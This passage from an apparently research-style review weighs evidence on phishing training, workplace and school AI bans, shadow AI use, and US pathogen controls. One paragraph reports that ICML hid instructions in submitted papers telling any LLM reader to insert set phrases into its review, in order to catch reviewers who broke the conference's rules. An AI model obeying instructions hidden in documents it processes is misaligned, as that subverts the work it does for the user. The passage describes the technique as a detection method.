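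Ho and colleagues partly answer this. If the whole difference arose because careful people were more likely to finish, those who finished the static pages of tips should have done better too, and they didn't. However, finishing a static page takes only a click, while finishing an interactive lesson means answering every question, so finishing the lesson may have been a better sign that someone was careful. The researchers leave the matter open, and the 19% is best read as a rough upper estimate of what full participation might achieve.

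Selection can also make training look harmful. Each additional static lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing a later test, but only employees who kept clicking on fake emails had the chance to complete several lessons.

### Can a lesson make people less careful?

Selection can't explain the results of an earlier experiment. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes work with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The company chose half of them at random to see a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering their password or enabling the small programs hidden in an attachment. Reading the page was optional.

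The trained half did worse, taking 2,730 dangerous actions (roughly 4.6% of emails) against 2,155 (roughly 3.7%) in the untrained half. One possible reason is a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the training page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is much less certain than the result.

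Training teaches people about phishing, reminds them that it exists, and hints that someone is tracking their mistakes. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate these effects in an experiment with 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Each employee received three simulated phishing emails in about six weeks. Some saw a lesson when they entered their login details. Others got no lesson, but the next morning received an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed.

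| What happened after a failure | Failed two of the three tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

These are shares of the employees who failed at least once. The lesson and the warning each reduced failures compared with doing nothing, and the difference between them was too small to rule out chance. On a looser measure, whether employees clicked the link at all, the warning did better than the lesson. The experiment therefore detected no benefit from the lesson's content beyond that of a warning.

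Lain and colleagues conclude that training works as a reminder. They interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests. Almost none had read the training page, and the few who had read it said they already knew the advice. One described getting through a full inbox: "You just click: Next, next, next". These employees had the knowledge, but they were busy and weren't thinking about phishing.

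The experiment never tested a reminder by itself, though. The warning also contained a threat and involved the manager, so deterrence could explain its success just as well. Promising people a box of chocolates for reporting fake emails made no measurable difference. Neither did compulsory lessons for people who had failed twice, but only about 20 people were in the group that tested this, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

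### Teaching everyone first

Optional lessons may be a poor test of training, since people skip them. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. Some employees watched videos and took a quiz, and others then practised on sample emails as well. Within three months, each of the 12,511 participants received one simulated phishing email. Among trained staff, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group. The practice exercises made no significant difference.

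The paper's title claims more than this result can support. Regulations required most staff to take the training on time, so the firm could put only 462 people in the control group. That small group leaves a rough 95% interval for the effect of training that runs from 2.1 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more. The firm's results therefore rule out a large benefit, but not a small one like the 1.7-point improvement at UC San Diego Health.

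Rozema and Davis also rated each email's difficulty with a scale from the US standards agency NIST, based on the number of clues that could give the email away and how well its story fits the recipient's job. Easy emails drew clicks from 7.0% of people and hard ones from 15.0%. Training appeared to help more with hard emails than with easy ones, by nine or ten percentage points. This would be valuable if confirmed, since skilled attackers write hard emails. But if the firm spread the emails evenly, only about 170 people in the control group received a hard one, so the result would need to be confirmed in another trial.

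### Knowing more and doing better

Individual trials can mislead, so researchers also pool them in a *meta-analysis*. One trial may score a quiz out of 20 while another counts clicks, and pooling them requires a common unit. The usual one is *d*, the standardised difference between two groups:

d = (average of the trained group − average of the untrained group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores on a security quiz have a standard deviation of 10 points and training raises the average by 5, d is 0.5. If training doesn't change the average, d is zero.

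*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies. Training had an effect size (d) of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.46) on things that are supposed to lead to safer behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 85% of untrained people. For behaviour itself, d was 0.36 (−0.09 to 0.80), which puts the average trained person ahead of about 64%.

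Because that interval includes zero, the studies don't establish that training changes behaviour. But Prümmer and colleagues' claim of "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour" is too strong. The best estimate is still 0.36, and the data fit an effect of 0.72 about as well as they fit no effect. They are also compatible with a tiny effect, like the one in the hospital system's trial, which a standard conversion puts at a d of about 0.06.

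Training improves what staff know more than what they do, so employers who judge a course by a quiz at the end may overestimate its effect on behaviour. Staff can get full marks and go back to clicking through their inboxes as before.

### The case that training works

Some recent research is more encouraging. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of a European group of 20 companies throughout 2024. Staff who fell for a simulated phishing email had to finish a short lesson before going back to work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

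Halving the failure rate would be a far better result than anything in the randomised trials, but the companies trained everyone, so there was no control group. The emails also varied enormously in how many people they fooled. A fake notification from a project-management tool fooled 36% of recipients, while two other emails fooled nobody. Sending emails that were easier to spot later in the year could have halved the rate without anyone learning anything. The researchers compare their final figure with an industry average of 4.1%, but that average comes from a training company and covers organisations that already train their staff.

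Tóth and colleagues also report that employees who got feedback after a failure were 70% less likely to fail again, but the 70% is actually the approximate share of people who failed once and never failed again. If nobody had learned anything and everyone had a 5.1% chance (the overall rate) of falling for each of ten emails, 78% of the people who failed at all would have failed exactly once. Some people are more gullible than others, which would lower that figure, so 70% is roughly what we would expect without any learning.

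The figures on new employees are slightly better evidence for training. When a group of newcomers joined, they made up less than 10% of staff but about 25% of the failures, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. Their colleagues may have learned from the programme, or the newcomers may not yet have known what a normal company email looks like.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied records of 17 simulated campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 staff. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the researchers tried to compensate for the lack of a control group with statistics. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Much of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click,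 so the researchers adjusted for such lasting differences and for each person's history of clicking and reporting.

Even after these adjustments, clicking and then seeing the lesson raised a person's chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. A lesson that worked well should have lowered it. But since every click came with a lesson, we can't tell whether the same people would have done better or worse without one. Any gullibility that the adjustments missed would also make the effect look too large, so Hydari and colleagues give a range instead of a single figure.

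Hydari and colleagues' most useful finding is that the extra risk fell to about 0.1 points, practically nothing, when the page discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and also urged people to report suspicious emails. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click next time than people who left within ten. The researchers suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is safe, which resembles the false sense of security in the 15-month experiment. But the university didn't assign the designs at random, so differences between the campaigns could also be responsible.

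### Why the results differ

| Study | Untrained control group | Lesson compulsory | Typical gap between tests | Outcome for trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Yes, except for the yearly course | Only the yearly course | One month | Slightly better |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | Yes | No | Two months | Worse |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | Yes | Only after two failures, in some groups | Two weeks or more | Better, but no better than after a warning |
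| Rozema and Davis | Yes, but small | Yes | One test only | No clear difference |
| Tóth and colleagues | No | Yes | One month | Failures halved over the year |
| Hydari and colleagues | No | No | Nearly three months | Clickers more likely to click again |

The most favourable result in the table comes from a study without a control group, which is probably not a coincidence. Emails can fool from 0% to 36% of people depending on the email, so a before-and-after comparison mostly measures the difference between the emails sent before training and those sent after. Randomised trials avoid this by sending the same emails to trained and untrained staff.

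Many of the older, more optimistic findings come from laboratory experiments, whose volunteers have agreed to spend time on training. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on it, whereas hospital staff typically spent a few seconds. Laboratory experiments can show that a lesson works on people who pay attention, but employers also need to know how many of their staff will do so.

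In research cited by Ho and colleagues, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to where they started within four or five months after training, and in one case within a month. If training mainly reminds people to be alert, its effect on behaviour may fade even sooner. This would help explain why lessons looked most useful when tests came a few weeks apart, achieved little at monthly intervals and did harm at two-month intervals. But these results come from three experiments that differed in other ways, including what counted as a failure, so the pattern is only suggestive.

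Together, the trials suggest that ordinary security training reduces mistakes by perhaps a tenth at best, and that it has to be repeated often for the effect to last. They don't rule out better results from other kinds of training. None tested, for example, regular one-to-one teaching by a person who could answer questions.

### From spotting fraud to using AI tools

None of these trials taught anyone to use an AI tool. Careless AI users differ from phishing victims in some ways that could make training more effective and in others that could make it less effective.

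The interviewed employees knew how to recognise phishing. Rules about AI are newer, and an office worker may not know which tools the employer has approved, or that a public chatbot sends whatever they paste to another company. Training fills gaps like these well, so a first course on AI should achieve more than a tenth annual course on phishing. Most of that benefit would come early, or after the rules change.

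People gain nothing by falling for a fake email, but they can save an hour by pasting a confidential file into a chatbot. A reminder may not help if they have already decided to paste the file to save time.

Checking an AI tool's work is the part of using it most like spotting phishing emails. Most answers look fine, the wrong ones look much like the right ones, and the reader is in a hurry. Knowledgeable employees kept clicking on fake emails under the same conditions, so telling staff that AI tools make mistakes will probably do as little for their vigilance as telling them that phishing exists.

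At UC San Diego Health, about 84% of staff were up to date with their compulsory security course in an average month, but being up to date had no visible bearing on who clicked on phishing links. This is a bad sign for the European Union's duty to support AI literacy, at least where employers meet it with an annual course and an attendance list.

Warnings at the moment of risk look more promising. In their 15-month experiment, Lain and colleagues also placed a short warning above some of the simulated emails, saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw the warning took 998 dangerous actions, two thirds fewer than the 2,994 taken by an equally large group that saw none. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did about as well. The nearest equivalent in an AI tool would be a message that appears when someone uploads a spreadsheet full of names and addresses.

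An employer can't count on two thirds, though. The company put these warnings only on its simulated emails, so staff could have learned that a warning always meant a fake. A real detector makes mistakes, and people stop noticing warnings that are often wrong. Many uploads of personal data are also legitimate, so the user has to decide whether the warning applies.

Making it easy to report problems also helped. The company gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and over the last five months of the experiment their reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns. About 10% of reports on the simulated emails arrived within five minutes, soon enough to warn other recipients. Reporting will work less well for AI tools, because any of the many recipients of a phishing campaign can report it, while often only the person who uploaded a file knows about it. That person has to admit a mistake,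 so an employer who punishes every mistake may hear about fewer of them.

A small training effect also helps more against careless AI use than against phishing. An attacker who fails to fool one employee can try the next, but careless uploads are mostly separate accidents, so preventing a tenth of them prevents about a tenth of the harm. In the earlier worked comparison, training prevented 20% of the harm from careless users. If it prevented only 10%, all else equal, its net benefit would fall from 100 to 40 where malicious users do much of the damage, far below the identity check's 120. Where careless users cause 900 of the 1,000 units of harm, it would fall from 155 to 65, but training would still rank first because both other measures have negative net benefits.

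A direct trial of AI training could follow the design of the best phishing trials. An employer would randomly assign staff to a course, a prompt at the moment of upload, both or neither, and then count uploads that break the rules. The count would have to include minor slips. If 10% of untrained staff break a rule during the trial and training reduces this to 8%, the trial would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the employer counts only serious breaches, and one untrained person in a thousand commits one, detecting the same one-fifth reduction would take about 350,000 people in each group.

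## What happens when organisations ban or permit AI tools

Training leaves employees free to choose which AI tools they use. An employer who doesn't trust them to choose well can ban some or all tools. Critics of bans say employees keep using AI through services the employer can't see.

Samsung imposed one of the best-known early bans. In April 2023, some of its engineers accidentally leaked internal source code by uploading it to ChatGPT, according to a company memo described by The Japan Times (2023). Samsung worried that the data would be stored on outside servers, where it would be hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. It soon banned generative AI tools in the division that makes its phones and appliances (Kim, 2023: *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*). Staff who misused ChatGPT risked losing their jobs (Fortune, 2023).

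Samsung's ban covered company-owned devices and internal networks. International Business Times UK's *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns* describes the ban as a temporary measure while the company worked to "create a secure environment" and prepared its own AI tools. The case shows why a company might want a ban, but Samsung doesn't appear to have published a count of leaks before and after, so it is unclear whether the ban reduced them.

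### How much AI use employers can't see

The largest academic survey of the problem is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Melbourne. The consultancy KPMG helped fund it. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of the respondents were workers.

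Among employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. An approved tool evidently doesn't always replace public ones.

The survey asked "At your work, how often have you…" and listed various kinds of behaviour:

- 48% had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer information, to a public AI tool.
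- 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines.
- 56% had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed.
- 57% had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

These figures count everyone who didn't answer "never". Only 34% had uploaded company information "sometimes" or more often. "Company information" is also broad and could include sales figures the company has already published. But people tend to under-report their own bad behaviour, even in an anonymous survey.

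Many employees don't know their organisation's rules on AI. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) surveyed 65 people at one software organisation about its AI policy. Forty-one weren't aware of any policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and only six said they knew and followed it.

A total ban is easy to understand. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that freelancers disagreed widely about what clients' AI policies allowed, except when a policy explicitly prohibited AI. They often thought that policies discouraging AI use allowed more than the clients intended, and that policies encouraging it allowed less.

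Figures from companies that sell software need more caution. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 report by IBM, which sells security products. According to the report, one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, and breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average. The cost difference is a correlation, and organisations that don't know what software their staff use may have weak security in other ways too.

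*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, June 2026) reported that two thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. The figure appears to come from PagerDuty, a software company. But only 6% of employees in the Melbourne survey said their employer had banned generative AI. Unless bans have since become far more common, most of these workers were probably using tools their employer had never approved, rather than defying a ban.

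### Are bans linked to more risky use?

The Melbourne survey contains the statistic that best supports critics of bans. Risky behaviour such as uploading company information was most common among employees whose employer had banned generative AI (67%). The figure was 56% where a policy guided AI use, 38% where employees didn't know if there was a policy, and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans "may be ineffective".

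This is a correlation, and the bans may not have caused the uploads, for several reasons. Samsung imposed its ban because of a leak. Employers with the most sensitive data have the most reason to impose a ban, and their staff have more to leak. The survey's category also includes breaking the employer's AI policy. If the percentages count that, they will be higher under a ban, where any use of generative AI is a breach, than where there is no policy to break.

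The percentages also appear to leave out people who don't use AI, including those who stopped because of a ban. A ban could therefore raise the percentage of users who behave riskily while reducing their number. Suppose 60 of every 100 employees use AI where there is no policy, and 33% of those users, about 20 people, behave riskily. If a ban leaves only 25 users and 67% of them behave riskily, that is about 17 people. With these percentages, a ban reduces the number of people behaving riskily if it cuts the number of AI users by more than about 51%.

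Bans evidently stop some people from using AI at work. In the survey, 27% of employees never used it, and 14% of that group, or nearly 4% of all employees, said one reason was that AI tools weren't approved or allowed. The survey didn't measure how far bans reduce use.

Other comparisons between organisations with and without rules are also correlations. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, apparently in early 2024. The 103 whose employers had an AI policy used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks and knew more about how it stores and processes data, although knowledge was low overall. Only 12 said they had to complete training before using it. The survey didn't cover what people had uploaded, so it can't show whether knowing more made them more careful.

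In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) studied 5,114 journals, 70% of which had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in these journals as in the rest. Of the 75,000 papers published since 2023 that they examined in full, only 76 disclosed any use of AI. Policies that rely on voluntary disclosure seem to achieve very little when nobody checks compliance.

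No published study appears to compare data leaks by employees with and without AI training, so the closest evidence comes from trials of phishing training.

### Do bans drive use underground?

Goyal's opinion column *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (2026) argues against bans. To prove its claim, researchers would have to ban AI for some people, chosen at random, then measure how much they still used it, how much of that use they admitted, and how much confidential material reached public tools. Evidence of hidden use alone would not be enough, because a ban could halve AI use, drive the rest into hiding and still reduce leaks.

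The closest thing to such a trial took place at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where thousands of researchers reviewed unpublished papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, run with the organisers, of two rules on using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. One rule banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

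The organisers randomly assigned the ban to 1,008 reviewers and the looser rule to 912, all of whom had said they would accept either. The researchers then ran 500 sampled reviews from each group through an AI-text detector. It classed 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 52.6%), against 35.4% under the looser rule (31.2% to 39.6%).

The total ban caused the share of reviews with signs of AI to fall by only a fifth, from about 65% to 52%. The detector makes mistakes, and it can't identify reviewers who used an LLM only to understand a paper.

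In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, which was less than the detector found. Detector errors may explain part of the gap. The survey also excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught, and honest reviewers may have been more willing to answer it. Still, some reviewers probably hid their use despite the anonymity.

Some reviewers also broke the looser rule. Of those under it, 91.5% reported using an LLM and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Under the ban, 22.5% reported using an LLM for any purpose, so no more than that can have reported one of these forbidden uses. Many reviewers had chosen their rule, so the comparison shows only a correlation, but it suggests that a ban can also reduce the kinds of use that matter most.

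The organisers enforced the ban by hiding instructions in each paper that told any LLM reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 506 reviewers and that the conference rejected 497 papers as punishment. But the method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, and mostly caught people careless enough to upload the paper and copy the LLM's answer.

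Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or unclear rules. Among reviewers who hadn't used an LLM, 62% said one reason was to comply with the policy. A ban therefore changes the behaviour of people who care about rules, even if enforcement is weak. Some respondents objected that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

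ICML's reviewers mostly worked outside the conference's control, whereas an employer can monitor work computers and dismiss people, so a workplace ban might work better. The experiment compared a ban with limited permission, not with no rule, and it didn't measure whether confidential papers leaked.

### Asking people not to use AI

In an older experiment, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) paid 720 online workers to summarise medical research. They randomly varied whether they asked workers not to use AI and whether they made AI harder to use, for example by disabling copying and pasting. They then compared the AI use workers admitted with an estimate based on the text of the summaries.

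| Request to workers | Copying and pasting | Estimated AI use | Admitted AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request not to use AI | Allowed | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| None | Disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Direct request not to use AI | Disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

When workers could copy and paste, the request barely changed how much they used AI but cut the share who admitted it by four fifths, as critics of bans would predict. But when the researchers disabled copying and pasting, workers who got the request used AI less and were more likely to admit using it. Each group had only about 80 people, so neither pattern is certain.

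The request and the obstacle together cut estimated use by over 40%, much more than either did alone. An employer might get a similar result by combining a clear rule with a block on work computers. But Veselovsky and colleagues warn that stricter measures can make the remaining use harder to detect. For example, disabling copy and paste removes one of the best clues that someone has used AI.

When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, some people probably looked for ways around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country. More people also began using parts of the anonymity network Tor that are designed to be hard to block. The ban probably caused both increases, since they appeared on the first working day after it began.

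These figures don't show how many Italians got back into ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that software developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban, so the ban kept at least some people out. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* found that productivity recovered fairly quickly, perhaps because people got around the block.

The strongest evidence shows that a ban reduces use, but that a lot of use continues in secret. Nobody appears to have shown that a ban increases the total risk. Critics are right that an employer can't assume a ban has worked, because people who ignore it have good reason to hide it.

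### An approved tool with limits

Many security specialists recommend giving staff an approved tool and controlling what they can do with it. For example, an insurance company whose staff want help summarising claims might proceed as follows:

1. **Provide an approved tool.** The company buys a business subscription that keeps its data out of the AI maker's training by default and lets it choose how long the maker stores the data. Staff log in with their work accounts. Customer files still go to another company, but under a contract.
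2. **Install a data-loss filter.** This software scans text and files before they leave a work computer. It looks for patterns such as card numbers, columns of names and birth dates, or a "confidential" label. Depending on its settings, it warns the employee, removes the details or blocks the upload. It can also redirect people from public chatbots to the approved one.
3. **Set permissions by role.** A claims handler may upload customer files, while a temporary worker may use the tool only with public documents. The company cancels access when someone leaves.
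4. **Keep logs.** The system records who sent what and when. If a login that usually handles 20 claims a day suddenly uploads 2,000, security staff can check whether an outsider has taken it over.

Some employers already limit how employees use AI tools and who can use them. Of the 103 employees in Nirschl and colleagues' survey who had a policy at work, 47 said they had to remove identifying details before using ChatGPT, 41 said there was a limit on how confidential a document could be, and 33 said only certain departments or users had access.

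The filter is the weakest part. It would probably have detected the New South Wales spreadsheet, which had thousands of rows of names and addresses. Samsung's source code would have been harder to detect, and a plan described in an employee's own words would be harder still.

Filters for confidential text can also raise more false alarms than correct ones. If staff paste text into the tool 10,000 times a day and 1% of those pastes are confidential, a filter that catches 90% of the confidential pastes and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Blocking every flagged paste would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, and some people would use AI tools on their phones instead. Warnings interrupt less, but people can click past them.

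No published experiment appears to compare blocking with warning people as they paste. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a panel that flagged sensitive details before ten volunteers sent them to a chatbot. Of the nine who tried to send such details, three anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Without the panel, most had shown no sign of thinking about privacy. The volunteers also did little to protect details the panel missed, so people may come to rely on an imperfect filter.

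*Safety Nudges* (2026) added warnings to ChatGPT and Claude for about a week. Every participant used the tools without warnings first, so any change could also reflect the passage of time. The phishing experiment, in which warnings cut dangerous actions by two thirds, is still better evidence that warnings work.

An approved tool reduces leaks only if it draws people away from public ones. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees would secretly use public AI tools under a ban, and 800 would use AI if the company provided an approved tool. The company exposes less data by providing the tool if fewer than 300 of those 800 (37.5%) also use public tools, assuming each person who does so leaks as much as under the ban. Providing the tool also means that 800 people do useful work with AI instead of 300.

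Staff may not like the approved tool. Kim and colleagues cite a study of a science organisation whose workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the approved internal ones. Logging could also put staff off, particularly if they think their manager will read what they write. An employer that wants to keep staff off public tools therefore needs to provide a tool that works about as well and say clearly who can read the logs.

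### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI in September 2026. Schools worry less about leaks than about harm to children's learning. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Klein (2026) links the restrictions to concern about overreliance on technology.

New York City banned generative AI for students up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children for the 2026–27 school year, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). High schools may use AI in limited ways, such as teaching AI literacy. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports exceptions for assistive technology used by students with disabilities and those learning English. Taitt's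 *No AI until high school* adds that teachers may still plan lessons with approved tools but may not use AI to grade students' work. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

Neither district appears to have published figures on compliance. Schools can control the devices children use in class, but not the ones they use for homework. In the Melbourne survey, 83% of students regularly used AI in their studies, and about two thirds had hidden their use of it or presented its output as their own. But most of these students were at university, so the figures may not apply to younger children.

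Hidden use also matters less to a school than to a company trying to protect its data. One secret upload can permanently expose a customer's file. A classroom ban can still make children practise writing and arithmetic without a chatbot, even if they use one at home, but it does little for learning that depends on homework.

It is uncertain whether children will learn more. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. A blanket ban prevents the more helpful use along with the less helpful one.

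New York's rule treats eighth and ninth graders differently, so researchers could use it to study the effects of a ban. They could compare how each grade's results change during the year with the changes in districts that have no ban. They would also need to survey students anonymously about AI use at home, because eighth graders might use chatbots just as much as before, but at home. Researchers couldn't tell from test scores alone whether that had happened or AI had never affected their learning much.

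## What controls on dual-use biology have achieved

Controls on biology have a much longer record than workplace and school rules on AI, most of which are less than four years old. In 1975 biologists agreed on voluntary limits to genetic engineering, and since 1997 US regulations have controlled transfers of the most dangerous pathogens. Governments, companies and scientists have since added codes of conduct, training, and checks on people, experiments and DNA orders.

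### A gate around dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria. The supplier sold only to established laboratories, but it accepted his order because he pretended to run one. He gave himself away when he phoned to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police recovered the vials unopened. No law prohibited him from owning the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015) recounts the case in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*. He co-chaired the committee that designed the first US rules in response, so he isn't a neutral judge of them.

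Those rules required laboratories to register only if they sent or received a listed pathogen. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax. The list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its stock since before April 1997 had never needed to register. Congress responded with laws in 2001 and 2002 that covered possession as well as transfers.

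The resulting Select Agent Program regulates a list of organisms and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and ricin, that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. A laboratory that wants to work with one must declare who will handle it, where and why. Inspectors visit before the laboratory gets its certificate, which it must normally renew every three years.

The FBI checks the records of each person who needs access, and the check is valid for three years. The law excludes eight groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. A laboratory that breaks the rules can be fined or lose its registration. Anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent without a peaceful purpose can get up to ten years in prison.

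Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must also assess staff before and during their access, put three physical barriers around the material, and brief staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. These rules are an early form of conditional access.

The Federal Select Agent Program reported 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. In 2012 there were more than 400 registered sites and over 13,000 approved people. During 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, about 0.4% of decisions. The most common reason for refusal was being in the United States illegally, which is weak evidence that someone planned an attack. But people who know they would fail may never apply, so the check probably keeps out more people than the programme refuses.

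### What the rules cost research

In 2010 Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a control. Morse reports how many papers each field produced per million dollars of funding, from which the cost of a paper follows:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
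|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

The cost of an anthrax paper rose almost sixfold, but the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by half. Allowing for that general increase, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

The rules may not be responsible for all of this. Morse points out that the comparison doesn't account for the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of working in high-containment laboratories. Funding also surged after the attacks, and a sudden increase in money tends to pay for some less productive work. The number of papers rose and more institutions took part, so the rules clearly didn't shut the field down. But many of the newcomers soon left, and international collaboration on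 anthrax declined.

Interviews with researchers support the idea that the rules caused part of the increase. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes Elizabeth Casman, one of Dias's co-authors, as saying that everyone she spoke to complained about the paperwork. They had to record precise volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that clearance to enter her laboratory's most secure area took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure area where they trained. Her laboratory also followed stricter Army rules, so the Select Agent Program wasn't the only cause of the delay.

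Researchers still mostly accept the principle of regulation. In a survey Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered the FBI check the most effective part of the rules. However, the respondents had passed the check themselves, and their opinion doesn't measure how many attacks it prevented.

### Why nobody knows how many attacks the rules prevented

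From 2004 to 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases, and no reports of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, a package that a delivery company had destroyed by mistake. In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and again no thefts. Releases include exposing a worker to an agent, and none that year made anyone ill. Even among people the FBI had checked, accidents were evidently far more common than known thefts.

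The absence of attacks is weak evidence that the rules work, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that, without the rules, someone would steal a pathogen from an American laboratory and use it as a weapon once every 20 years on average. There would be a 33% chance of no such attack in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024. Comparing countries doesn't help much either, because most have never had a bioterrorist attack, whatever their laws. Germany is one possible comparison, since it passed no new biosecurity law after 2001. It continued to rely on older safety laws, under which the state licenses scientists who work with dangerous pathogens.

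A count of thefts can also miss serious ones. Living material grows, so a thief needs only a few drops and can leave the stock looking untouched. A team from Sandia National Laboratories warned the Army of this problem in 2002, according to ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax*.

Locking up laboratory stocks also can't remove every source, because many listed organisms occur in nature and someone with the right training may be able to isolate them. The case for restricting access is strongest for agents that no longer circulate, such as the smallpox virus.

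### The insider at Fort Detrick

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports an expert committee's finding that the scientific evidence couldn't by itself establish where the spores came from. The Justice Department replied that its conclusion rested on the investigation as a whole.

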